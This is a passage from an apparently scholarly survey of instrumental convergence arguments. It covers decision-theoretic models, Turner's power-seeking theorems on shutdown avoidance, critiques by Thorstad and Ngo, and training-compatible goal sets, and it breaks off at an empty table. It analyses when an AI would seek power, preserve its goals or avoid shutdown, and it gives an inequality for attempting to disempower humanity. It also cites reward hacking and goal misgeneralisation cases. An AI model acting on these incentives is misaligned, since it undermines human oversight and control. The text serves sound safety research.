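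Another reader objected that Gallow compares whole plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. The reader imagined an agent with a million moves, each making a small edit to the world. The agent can use its first move to get better technology, which makes every later edit ten times as large. Given one particular plan that begins with the technology and one that doesn't, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. But the best plan for nearly every agent might still begin with the technology.

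A smaller example combines the two objections. An agent can turn a dial one notch left or right, or it can first upgrade its tools and then turn the dial ten notches left or right. Either way, it chooses between two final settings. If all four settings have independent random values, as in Gallow's model, the best one is equally likely to be near or far, so half of all agents will upgrade. If similar settings instead have similar values, the two near settings are worth almost the same, while the two far ones are different enough to have unrelated values. In effect there are three values, two of which require the upgrade, so about two-thirds of agents will upgrade if doing so has no drawback. The upgrade is then a convergent means, even though it does not increase the number of choices.

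Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what random desires would favour in the million-move case. More plans begin with the technology, which counts in its favour, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He said he had used the most natural probability distribution he could think of, to be charitable to a thesis whose defenders hold that a superintelligence could want anything, and that he would like to hear of a better one if it exists.

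It is fair to ask anyone who says that power serves "most" goals how they are counting goals. One of Gallow's critics thought that the only non-arbitrary way is to look at the goals that training actually produces (discussed in a later section). But the objections also limit what Gallow's negative findings show. He finds no general bias towards resources partly because he treats an agent's desires about similar worlds as unrelated, so an agent with more ordinary goals might have such a bias.

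### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow considers preserving one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires it. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to whatever ends one has, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. They argue that giving up a goal does not violate means-rationality, because by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it.

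In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. According to the paper's argument, she can leave the button alone without ever being irrational, because on the first day she paints, as her goal requires, and on the second day she no longer has the goal. The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that. Southan's answer to a similar case was that such an agent fails by the standard of "the goal" but never by the standard of "her goal".

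The two sides score the future differently. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips today. It can keep its goal and make ten more tomorrow, or switch its goal to cakes tonight and make ten cakes tomorrow. If we score both days by today's goal, keeping the goal gives 20 and switching gives 10. If we score each day by the goal the agent has on that day, both options give 20, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. One commenter pointed out that an agent that scores each day this way would want to switch at once to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Southan replied to another commenter that the paper's claim is only that it would not be instrumentally irrational for AI systems to change their goals, not that they will.

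In Gallow's model, the agent scores every world by its present desires, including worlds in which its desires have changed. The bias towards keeping desires depends on this. If Southan and his co-authors are right, rationality alone does not require an agent to score worlds this way, so the model must assume it separately.

There is some reason to think the assumption will hold for systems that carry out long tasks. Marian's first day of painting is worthwhile only if it helps make the wall blue on the second day. If she considers tomorrow's wall when deciding whether to paint, it would be strange for her to ignore it when deciding whether to press the button. Southan accepted in the discussion that AI systems might protect their goals for this kind of reason. But that would be a fact about how particular systems work, while the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to any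 rational agent, however alien.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how goals are distributed, and reaches a conclusion more favourable to seeking power. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utilities can come from any distribution that meets three conditions: swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely, every assignment of utilities is possible, and the agent is almost certain to value some outcomes more than others. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

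A lottery here assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Each strategy an agent could follow from its position corresponds to a lottery, and Tarsney treats a position as more powerful if it offers a larger set of lotteries. He then asks how a random agent would choose between two positions that differ in power. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1.

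The answer depends on what "larger" means. On the simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Power in this sense is strictly convergent. Suppose one position lets an agent have outcome *a* or *b*, and another lets it have *a*, *b* or *c*. One random agent in three likes *c* best and chooses the larger set. The others are indifferent between the two positions, and half of them choose the larger set by chance, so two-thirds of all agents choose it.

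Power is absolutely convergent if the more powerful position extends the range of available lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) in every direction. Suppose an agent can aim for any one of three outcomes, with a 50 percent chance of getting the one it aims for and a 25 percent chance of getting each of the others. With money, those chances would be 60 percent and 20 percent. So every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better with the money.

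It is tempting to go further and count a position as more powerful if it offers more lotteries, whichever outcomes they concern. But then the prediction gets weaker. Suppose one position offers a single lottery, which gives *a* a probability of 1/2, *b* 1/3 and *c* 1/6. Another offers two lotteries, and both favour *b*:

- 1/3 for *a*, 1/2 for *b* and 1/6 for *c*
- 1/6 for *a*, 2/3 for *b* and 1/6 for *c*

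If we swapped the labels *a* and *b* in the first position, the second position would offer everything the first does and more. Yet an agent will choose the first position if it prefers *a* to *b* and the second if it prefers *b* to *a*. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so power in this sense is only weakly convergent.

Results like these can look trivial. Gallow remarks that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents will make sacrifices for power. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its range in every direction.

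He also derives some of Bostrom's list from them. An agent can always ignore the information it gathers, so free information never shrinks its set of lotteries. A dead agent has only one lottery left, which a living agent can roughly reproduce by doing nothing, so survival gives at least as much power as death and usually more.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less about survival than this suggests. When death would only take away an agent's later choices, Gallow's bias towards keeping choices also favours survival. They differ over whether a living agent that does nothing gets the same outcome as a dead one. Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices and fate, so an agent might prefer the world in which it dies even if everything else is the same. He thinks real decisions are like this. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might dislike taking time off to seize resources.

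Tarsney acknowledges that an agent could be averse to power-seeking itself, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. He therefore thinks agents might still, on balance, be more likely to choose the more powerful position.

### Where power cannot be ranked

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking all positions by power will predict what a random agent chooses in such cases.

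In the four-outcome case of the proof, an agent must choose between two positions. In one, it can remove any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three at 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. If it removes the bad outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it raises the probability of one good outcome to 1/2, its expected utility is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, because the bad outcome can still happen. An agent that is hard to please assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it removes a bad outcome and 1/2 if it raises the probability of the good one to 1/2.

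| Agent | Remove one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent will probably choose to remove an outcome if nearly all agents are easy to please, and to raise one if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can meet Tarsney's three conditions, as long as each includes a small share of agents with other utilities. So whichever position we rank as more powerful, most agents in one of these populations will choose the other.

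For agents in general, raising an outcome is better when the best and worst utilities add up to more than the two in the middle. If we draw the four utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this is true exactly half the time, so we can't predict the choice. To predict it, we would need to know something about what the agents want, such as whether they mainly fear a few terrible outcomes or hope for a few excellent ones.

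### Near-absolute power

The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any agent, because absolute power guarantees the agent's favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

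For example, suppose the two agents above currently have no influence, and each of the four outcomes has a probability of 25 percent. The agent that is easy to please then has an expected utility of 0.75, and the one that is hard to please has 0.25. Near-absolute power might let an agent give any outcome a probability of 97 percent, leaving 1 percent for each of the others. This would raise expected utility to 0.99 for the agent that is easy to please and 0.97 for the other, so both would take the power if they gave up nothing to get it.

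The agent that is hard to please would take greater risks for near-absolute power than the one that is easy to please. Suppose failure has a utility of 0. The agent that is hard to please should try if its chance of success is above about 26 percent (0.25/0.97), while the one that is easy to please should try only if its chance is above about 76 percent (0.75/0.99). Tarsney therefore says that near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless they already have very good prospects or seeking it has very large downsides.

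How much instrumental convergence predicts depends on the world AI agents will live in. If some of them have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the prediction is fairly informative even when their goals are unknown. If they live among many other powerful agents, as people and companies do now, none of them can hope for anything like absolute power, and trying to gain more power is often risky. Tarsney thinks the argument may then be relatively uninformative.

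### Seeking power to a catastrophic degree

An agent can also have a great deal of power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and will not give way, and only then does a power-seeking agent have a reason to disempower others.

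Partly for this reason, the argument for existential risk needs more than the pursuit claim. Thorstad calls the claim it needs "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things such as power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks most people find ruling the world unappealing, and not just because they would be unlikely to manage it.

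We can write the condition for such an attempt as an inequality. Let *q* be the agent's chance of success, *G* the gain to its other goals if it succeeds, *H* how much it minds disempowering humanity, and *L* what it loses if it fails. The agent will try if

q × (G − H) > (1 − q) × L

With an even chance of success, a gain of 10 and a loss of 4, the agent will try if *H* is below 6. A decent agent in the position of Thorstad's bank robber has a very large *H*, so it will not try even if success is certain.

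Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to lead an agent to disempower humans. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent minds human disempowerment far less than it should, so *H* is too small. In "rapid swamping", the agent values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm, so *G* is too large. Ordinary misalignment need not involve either. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea has an undesirable goal, but it would not disempower humans to achieve it.

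Those who expect severe misalignment cite cases in which training produced the wrong goal. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another, which was supposed to keep tomatoes watered, put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any dry ones. Thorstad accepts that such failures will happen, but notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires.

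He also argues that language models understand human values too well to make such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence about *H*. The model could identify what people would object to, but a system can recognise that an act is harmful and still give the harm little weight when carrying out a task.

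Ignorance about an agent's goals does not settle the size of *H* either. If an agent's desires are random, it is as likely to welcome the disempowerment of humanity as to mind it, so *H* is zero on average. A random agent with a good chance of near-absolute power is therefore dangerous, but largely because the model includes no particular concern for people. Thorstad concludes that any argument for catastrophic power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how the agent learns, what environments it trains in and how its designers built it. Anyone making such an argument about a given system would have to show that training leaves *H* small or *G* enormous, and that the system will at some point have a good enough chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile.

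## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Gallow and Tarsney used decision theory to describe agents with unknown goals. Other researchers have proved related results in the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) contains the best known of these, a proof that in many environments where someone could shut an agent down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. The implications for AI systems depend on how Turner and colleagues count reward functions and on what the model assumes about the agent.

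### The model and its measure of power

A Markov decision process describes an agent's surroundings as a list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent receives for each time step it spends there. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected total of these discounted rewards.

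Suppose an agent stands at a junction with two doors. One leads to a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. The other leads to the entrance of a room, where the agent spends one step before going to a desk or a window. The shutdown state, the desk and the window are resting states, meaning the agent can remain in them indefinitely.

Let the shutdown state have a reward of 5, the desk 10, and everything else 0. If γ is 0.9, shutting down earns 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45, and going to the desk earns 10 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 81. If γ is 0.4, shutting down earns about 3.3 and going to the desk about 2.7, so an agent that discounts this heavily gets more reward by shutting down than by taking an unrewarded step at the entrance to reach the desk. As γ approaches 1, the extra step matters less, and the choice comes to depend only on which resting state has the highest reward.

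Turner and colleagues measure the power that a state gives an agent by how well the agent could do from there, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- V*(s) is the discounted total that an optimal policy earns if it starts in state s.
- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it gets whatever it does next.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor cancels this.
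- E takes the average over the reward functions that the agent might have.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent receives one random reward forever. The entrance to the room has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can choose the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

Because V* assumes an optimal policy, POWER can include abilities the agent doesn't have in any ordinary sense. For example, some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

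### Counting reward functions by relabelling

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start with any one reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They say that most reward functions favour one act over another if, whichever reward function they start with, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first act as favour the second.

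In the example, suppose γ is close to 1 and the three resting states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders.

| Shutdown | Desk | Window | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Room |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Room |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Room |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Room |

Shutdown is best in two of the six reward functions and the room in four. The ratio is the same for any three distinct rewards, because each reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into two that favour the room, one by swapping shutdown's reward with the desk's and the other by swapping it with the window's.

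If the room has k resting states, shutdown brings the total to k + 1, and the highest reward is equally likely to be at any of them. The share of relabellings that favour avoiding shutdown is therefore k/(k + 1), which is 90 percent when the room has nine resting states and 99.9 percent when it has 999.

(The share for two resting states happens to equal the POWER of the entrance, but only because the random rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different distribution would change the POWER and leave the share at two-thirds.)

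Counting relabellings amounts to treating them all as equally likely. Tarsney makes the same assumption about his random agents and justifies it as a way to represent ignorance of an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice.

### The two main theorems

Both theorems compare sets of options. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first.

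The first theorem holds at every discount rate. It applies when the options an agent has after one action include a copy of the options it has after another. For most reward functions, the first action then leads to at least as much POWER, provided that the agent cannot return to its starting state after taking the second. The first action also tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking one of those actions at the start.

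In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Turner illustrated this with a trip to the grocery store. You can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you hate them. If you say you hate them, you can still do everything you could have done after asking for a lift, except get the lift. Turner called the condition "pretty delicate", because the copy has to be exact.

The junction example doesn't meet this condition. After shutting down, the agent stays in the shutdown state forever, but it can't stay at the entrance to the room forever. If it could, swapping the labels of the entrance and the shutdown state would be enough to produce a copy, and the theorem would apply at every discount rate.

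The second theorem is for agents that maximize only their average reward in the long run, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1. For these agents, all that matters is where they end up, which is either a resting state or a repeating pattern of states. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns that could be optimal, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. So for any given resting state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. A robot that follows an optimal policy might still pass through an ordinary resting state, such as the middle of a room, on its way elsewhere. But it cannot leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid shutdown altogether.

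The second theorem covers the junction, where the desk and the window form a larger set than shutdown alone. But it assumes that only the long-run average reward matters, so a delay or other drawback that eventually ends has no effect. This excludes most of the drawbacks that Gallow raised, and it means the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that wants its milk as soon as possible.

An act can also lead to more POWER without being optimal for most reward functions, so the value claim does not imply the pursuit claim even for perfectly optimal agents. Turner imagined being able to teleport to any place on Earth except one. You could use a step to upgrade your ability so that you could reach the last place too, but for most destinations you would do better to go straight there. In a similar example in the paper, one act leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER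 of 2/3, yet the second act is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

### What the theorems leave as conjecture

Neither theorem is about acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states.

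Optimality makes the conjecture harder to prove for some resources. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner, gave the familiar example of an agent that wants more computers so that it can calculate more digits of pi. The optimal policy in a Markov decision process writes down the correct digits without calculating them, so extra computers do not help it. Turner agreed that the model does not cover an agent's reasoning about its own thinking. The theorems assume an extremely capable agent, so they leave out one of the main reasons an agent with limited abilities would want resources.

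*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that treats resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and its agent adds up how much it values each one. The agent does not mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to do so if they would do more for its goals elsewhere. This gives it a reason to take resources from people, but only if it places little or no value on what happens where people live. Tarsney also notes that the model makes detailed assumptions about how regions change and how resources produce more resources, which limits how well it supports a claim about a wide range of situations.

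### From optimal to retargetable agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument does not require an optimal agent. It requires only a decision-making process that we can redirect from one kind of outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the reward function.

A reward function favours the room if it makes the agent more likely to end up there than to shut down, and favours shutdown if the reverse is true. The agent's way of making decisions is *retargetable* from shutdown to the room if some swap of labels turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours the room. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same reward function twice, then at least n times as many relabellings favour the room as favour shutdown. The proof counts as before, matching each reward function that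 favours shutdown with n others that favour the room. Turner and colleagues had asked whether larger sets of options produce stronger tendencies, and this result shows that they do.

A satisficer accepts anything good enough. Suppose one chooses at random among the resting states with a reward of at least 3. In the first four rows of the table, shutdown and one place in the room are good enough, so the satisficer is equally likely to choose either. In the last two rows, only the desk and the window are good enough, so it always chooses the room. The satisficer is therefore more likely to choose the room under two of the six relabellings, and more likely to choose shutdown under none. Averaged over all six, it shuts down one time in three, as often as the maximiser does.

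Even an agent that always chooses the *lowest* reward goes to the room in four rows out of six. Any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes has the same tendency. This weakens the case that AI systems would be safe if they only aimed for good enough results.

The extended theorem no longer assumes that an agent takes the *best* means to its ends, but it still requires the agent to choose among outcomes and to be able to bring about the one it chooses. An agent that picks one of the three resting states at random and goes there will shut down a third of the time. An agent that picks a door at random will shut down half the time, because it is choosing between two doors rather than among three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

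### What retargetability asks of training

In reinforcement learning, training takes a reward function as input and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. A training process is retargetable from shutdown to other outcomes if swapping the rewards would make it produce policies that tend not to shut down whenever it would otherwise produce policies that tend to.

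They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. Suppose training rewards a policy for the items it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword is a few rooms away. If training produces a policy that stays in the first room for the key, we can swap the rewards for keys and swords and see whether training now produces a policy that leaves for the sword.

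DQN, an early algorithm that learns to play video games, explores too little to leave the first room, so rewards elsewhere never affect what it learns. A later algorithm called Go-Explore explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably highly retargetable. They expect other useful training methods to be retargetable too, because a useful method can teach many different tasks. On this view, the reinforcement learning agents of the time did not resist shutdown, because such behaviour was too complicated for them to learn, and better training would remove that obstacle.

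Training must meet two conditions besides good exploration to satisfy the definition. First, changing the rewards must change which outcomes the trained policy brings about, including in situations where it could gain power. Second, the relabelled reward functions must be among those we are considering, since otherwise we cannot count them. Turner and Tadepalli call it speculation that different rewards would train different internal goals into a capable agent. The next section covers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's later attempt to extend the theorems to trained agents, and Turner's later doubts about how much we can learn about such agents from the theorems.

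### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument for existential risk needs to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters mainly later, as a reply to people who say we could switch such a system off. An agent that avoids shutdown might want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Being better able to do any of these things would give it more POWER, as the theorems define it.

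One reply is that people control the off switch. If an agent can be sure of staying on only by controlling everyone who might switch it off, a strong enough preference for staying on gives it a reason to disempower them. Thorstad accepts that the argument would succeed if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, but the theorems do not show that agents would see it that way. In the junction example, the agent avoids shutdown by walking through the other door, and nobody tries to stop it.

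Turner also replied in the AXRP interview that power is useful to almost everyone, so people already compete for it, and few easy ways to gain it are likely to remain. He therefore expected that most straightforward ways for an AI system to gain power would involve taking it from people. He had some preliminary results on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss, but said he had no formal answer for other cases.

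This reply is plausible, but competition also makes seeking power riskier, and the theorems handle such risks poorly. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in the environment makes it hard to find the copies their second theorem requires.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks what would happen if we replaced the shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

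Suppose Dreamland has 98 resting states and the room still has two. The highest reward is then in Dreamland for 98 percent of relabellings. When there was a single shutdown state, only a third of relabellings favoured it. The reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown should now lead us to expect nearly all of them to go to Dreamland and stay there.

Thorstad argues that the theorems have a problem whether or not agents would go to Dreamland. If they would, we could remove the danger by building one and telling them about it. If they wouldn't, because they see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally, then we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, and counting states was the reason for expecting them to avoid shutdown.

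A defender could accept the first option and still deny that Dreamland makes us safe. Nothing can end Dreamland in Thorstad's model, but a real one would run on a computer that somebody could unplug, so an agent that wanted to stay there would have a reason to protect the computer. Developers would also have little use for an agent that went to Dreamland instead of working, and would presumably train it to do something else.

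The second option seems closer to the truth. A defender can accept it too, but only by giving up counting states. Most goals we can describe concern certain features of the world, such as whether the milk has arrived. If an agent's goal doesn't distinguish between the 98 states in Dreamland, they all have the same reward and should count as one, which brings us back to a third. We would then have to treat the room the same way. If the agent cares only about delivering milk and has already delivered it, the desk, the window and the shutdown state are all equally good, so it has no reason to avoid any of them. An agent's reason to avoid shutdown therefore depends on how many differences it cares about, and how many of those it could still affect if it stayed on. This depends on the agent's goals, which the theorems were meant to let us ignore.

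### How the count depends on the description

The same difficulty arises without any trick like Dreamland. Turner and colleagues used *Pac-Man*, a video game in which ghosts kill the player, as an example. They assume that each game ends on a screen showing the final state of the board, so a player who survives for longer can still reach thousands of different final states, and most reward functions favour avoiding the first ghost. Filan pointed out in the interview that if every game ended on the same "game over" screen, there would be only one final state. Turner agreed that agents that care only about their long-run average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. He suggested using a discount rate slightly below 1 instead, so that what happens before the end still counts, and suspected that the result would still hold if the copies were only approximate.

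The result also depends on whether we count outcomes or actions. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that a player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend only on the first move, four-fifths of relabellings favour one of the other four moves, all of which lead to death, but if rewards depend on later states of the game, most relabellings favour the ladder.

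The tendency can disappear if the agent cares about everything it does and sees. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps, and pressing the left button at the first step kills it. In the model, a dead agent still presses buttons, but they do nothing. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of presses, 512 begin with the left button. If the agent can have any preferences about entire sequences, relabellings are equally likely to favour either button at the first step. If it cares only about what it observes, and a living agent observes something different after each sequence, the left button leads to one outcome and the right button to 512, so more than 99 percent of relabellings favour the right button.

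In the interview, Turner described this as a general result for environments without chance events, and concluded that how we specify an agent's objective matters a great deal. He thought that goals about observations or outcomes lead to strong instrumental convergence, whereas an agent that rates its actions directly (for example, by how much a person would approve of them) need not show any without further assumptions. This helps identify which kinds of goals to worry about, but it also means that we need to know what kind of goal a system has before we can use the theorems to conclude that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

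### Relabelled goals and actual ones

Even if we agree on how to describe the outcomes, Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent from relabellings. He imagines that he could help an old lady cross the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them a crime gets the highest value. But he did not get his values by a random draw from the 24, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the share of relabellings that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

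In his 2024 paper, Thorstad makes a related objection. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, so they describe what might happen if designers used no judgement, but we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make.

Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The count gives some support to this. If designers' mistakes are unrelated to whether a reward function favours shutdown, and nearly all alternatives favour avoiding it, then most mistakes will produce a reward function that favours avoiding it. Real mistakes are less random. A developer might reward a coding agent for passing tests when she wants a program that works, but she is very unlikely to swap the reward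 for repairing a program with the reward for breaking into a computer. Training might well be retargetable, in that an agent rewarded for break-ins would probably learn to commit them. But to predict what her agent will do, we need to know which rewards she is likely to use and what policies training produces from them.

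## From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner at first thought that we could learn a lot about trained policies from results about optimal ones. Richard Ngo, who co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, disagreed in a long online exchange, and Turner later decided that Ngo had been right.

### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

Ngo accepted Turner's conclusion for a highly intelligent agent that could already make long-term plans but had no goals. Such an agent would probably develop convergent instrumental goals if it were trained on a random reward function. But training starts with a neural network with random weights. Ngo expected such a network to quickly get stuck on some mediocre behaviour that no slight change would improve, without ever learning to represent goals.

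Ngo also doubted that knowing the optimal policy helps us predict what a trained one will do, even where training works well. The arrangement of human neurons that would be best for having descendants would probably include vast knowledge at birth, but this doesn't help us predict how people behave. And we can often make useful predictions without knowing the optimal policy. Ngo knew almost nothing about how to play the video game *StarCraft* optimally, but he could say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

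Turner replied that developers often use training algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He acknowledged that these proofs cover only algorithms that keep a separate entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. He also defended optimal agents as a simplification that researchers could later relax, and argued that we can sometimes rule out a behaviour without being able to predict what an agent will do. Turner could not say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that an agent would achieve most goals better by staying on, a more intelligent agent can see it too.

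The chess comparison works only if the agent has a goal, as Kasparov does. Ngo answered that instrumental convergence concerns the goals an agent has learned, which may be very different from the reward functions developers could use. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing ones that plan towards outcomes. Agents could then do well on almost any reward function without developing convergent instrumental goals.

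Turner agreed that this was important but continued to defend the theorems. In a note he added later, he called ignoring Ngo on this point a serious error. He now thought the theorems were interesting as results about the utilities that a planner inside an agent assigns to outcomes, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function. In a later essay, he jokingly described two of his own papers as being about irrelevant counting arguments.

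Suppose a trained network contains a planner that scores the three outcomes of the junction in the previous section (being shut down, ending up at the desk and ending up at the window) and chooses the one with the highest score. The planner avoids shutdown for two-thirds of the ways to assign three different scores to these outcomes. The trainers' reward function affects the choice only because it helped to shape the scores. To apply the theorem to a trained policy, we therefore need to know whether training produces such a planner and which scores it is likely to give.

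### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, made the most direct attempt to extend the theorems to trained agents. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training.

The central idea of "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" is the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains all the goals that would have produced the behaviour seen in training. The paper divides the possible states into those that the agent visited during training and those that it did not. A goal belongs to the set if the trained agent's action in every visited state is the best one according to that goal.

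They illustrate this with a 2022 experiment in CoinRun, a video game. Training rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. An agent with the goal of reaching the coin would have behaved the same as one with the goal of reaching the end, so both goals belong to the set. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The feedback in CoinRun was correct, because the agent earned reward only when it reached the coin. Language models can misgeneralise too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes multiple-choice training in which the correct answer was always option A, and the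 model learned to choose answers by their position.

### Swapping rewards that training never tested

Krakovna and Kramar put the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. If it shuts down, it collects the reward for the shutdown state once. If it stays on, it can reach other states, one of which we call x, that it can return to repeatedly or remain in.

Let r(off) and r(x) be the values of the two states under the agent's goal, and let V be the number of times the agent would visit x, with later visits discounted. For example, if the agent can reach x in one step and stay there, V is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Apart from a factor of γ common to both options, shutting down is worth r(off) and going to x is worth V × r(x).

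The proof then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the agent's goal favours shutdown. Then r(off) is at least V × r(x). If V is greater than 1, r(off) must be greater than r(x).
2. Swap the two values. Going to x is now worth V times the larger value, and shutting down is worth only the smaller one, so the new goal favours staying on.
3. The agent visited neither state during training, so the new goal fits its training behaviour as well as the old one did.
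4. If there are n states like x, there are n such swaps. Each puts the larger value in a different place, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown there are at least n that favour avoiding it.

With r(off) at 10, r(x) at 0.5 and V at 10, shutting down is worth 10 and going to x is worth 5. After the swap, shutting down is worth 0.5 and going to x is worth 100.

At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

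| Number of states it could keep returning to (n) | Share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|
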